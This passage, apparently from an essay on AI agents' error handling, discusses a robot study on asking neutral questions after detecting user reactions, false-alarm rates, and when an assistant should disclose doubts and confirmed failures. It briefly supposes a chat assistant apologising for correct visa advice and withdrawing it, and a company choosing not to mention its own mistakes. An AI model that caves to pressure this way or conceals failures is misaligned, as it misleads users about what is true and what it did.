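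In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025), when a person's face or words suggested a problem, the robot arm paused and asked a neutral question, such as "Is everything going according to plan?" It never asked whether it had made a mistake, and it apologised only after the person confirmed one. If the person said all was well, the robot temporarily became less sensitive to facial expressions.

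Fourteen people worked with this robot, and another 14 worked with one that waited for them to report errors. The first group was more satisfied with how the robot handled errors (a median of 6.25 out of 7, compared with 5). In interviews, participants also spoke well of the questions that false alarms had triggered. One person doubted that the robot could fix an error and hadn't planned to report it, but did so when the robot asked.

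The study doesn't show how much harm a needless apology does, because no robot in it apologised without asking. It also covered only one session. Satisfaction ratings might not reveal the harm, since Harland and colleagues report that apologies tend to make people like a system more. If a chat assistant apologises for correct advice about a visa and withdraws it, the user may like the apology but end up with the wrong visa.

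### Which doubts to share

One view is that a system should tell users about every doubt. Xu argues that people forgive an agent more readily if it explains why it failed, though the study didn't measure this. A stronger argument for telling users is that the system often lacks the information to judge which doubts matter. The airline has no record of the customer's hotel reservation, so it can't tell how much a small doubt about the date would worry them. A company also has an interest in deciding that its own mistakes aren't worth mentioning.

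The opposing view is that a system should mention only doubts that would change what the user does. Tabatabaei and colleagues lean this way when they suggest that a robot may not always need to announce a failure, as with the freeze. False alarms are another reason for restraint. At Advani's loosest setting, the classifier flags 200 of 1,000 runs, and 62 of those are failures. If the agent passed on every flag, 138 customers would get a needless warning, and customers who get many needless warnings may stop reading them. If the agent first read the records back, with the error rates assumed earlier, it would send about 50 correct warnings and 6 needless ones, but it would miss 12 failures that the classifier had flagged.

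The second view is more practical for doubts, provided that the system considers the user's situation as well as the probability of failure. A customer can do nothing useful about a 10% chance that a refund due next week is missing, and the airline can check again tomorrow. But if the flight leaves in two hours, a 10% chance that the booking wasn't changed is worth mentioning immediately, because the customer could go to the wrong gate. The system can log smaller doubts in a record that the customer can read, which partly addresses the worry that companies will hide their mistakes.

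The agent should tell the customer about any confirmed failure that affects their money or plans, even if it has already fixed the problem. The customer may have acted on the false message in the meantime, for instance by cancelling a hotel booking.

When the task is giving advice, the system often can't resolve the doubt itself, so how it words its warning matters more. A warning like "I'm not sure this rule covers people with a residence permit, so check that before you book" lets a traveller know what to check and when, whereas "I may be wrong" applies to every answer and gives the user nothing to act on.
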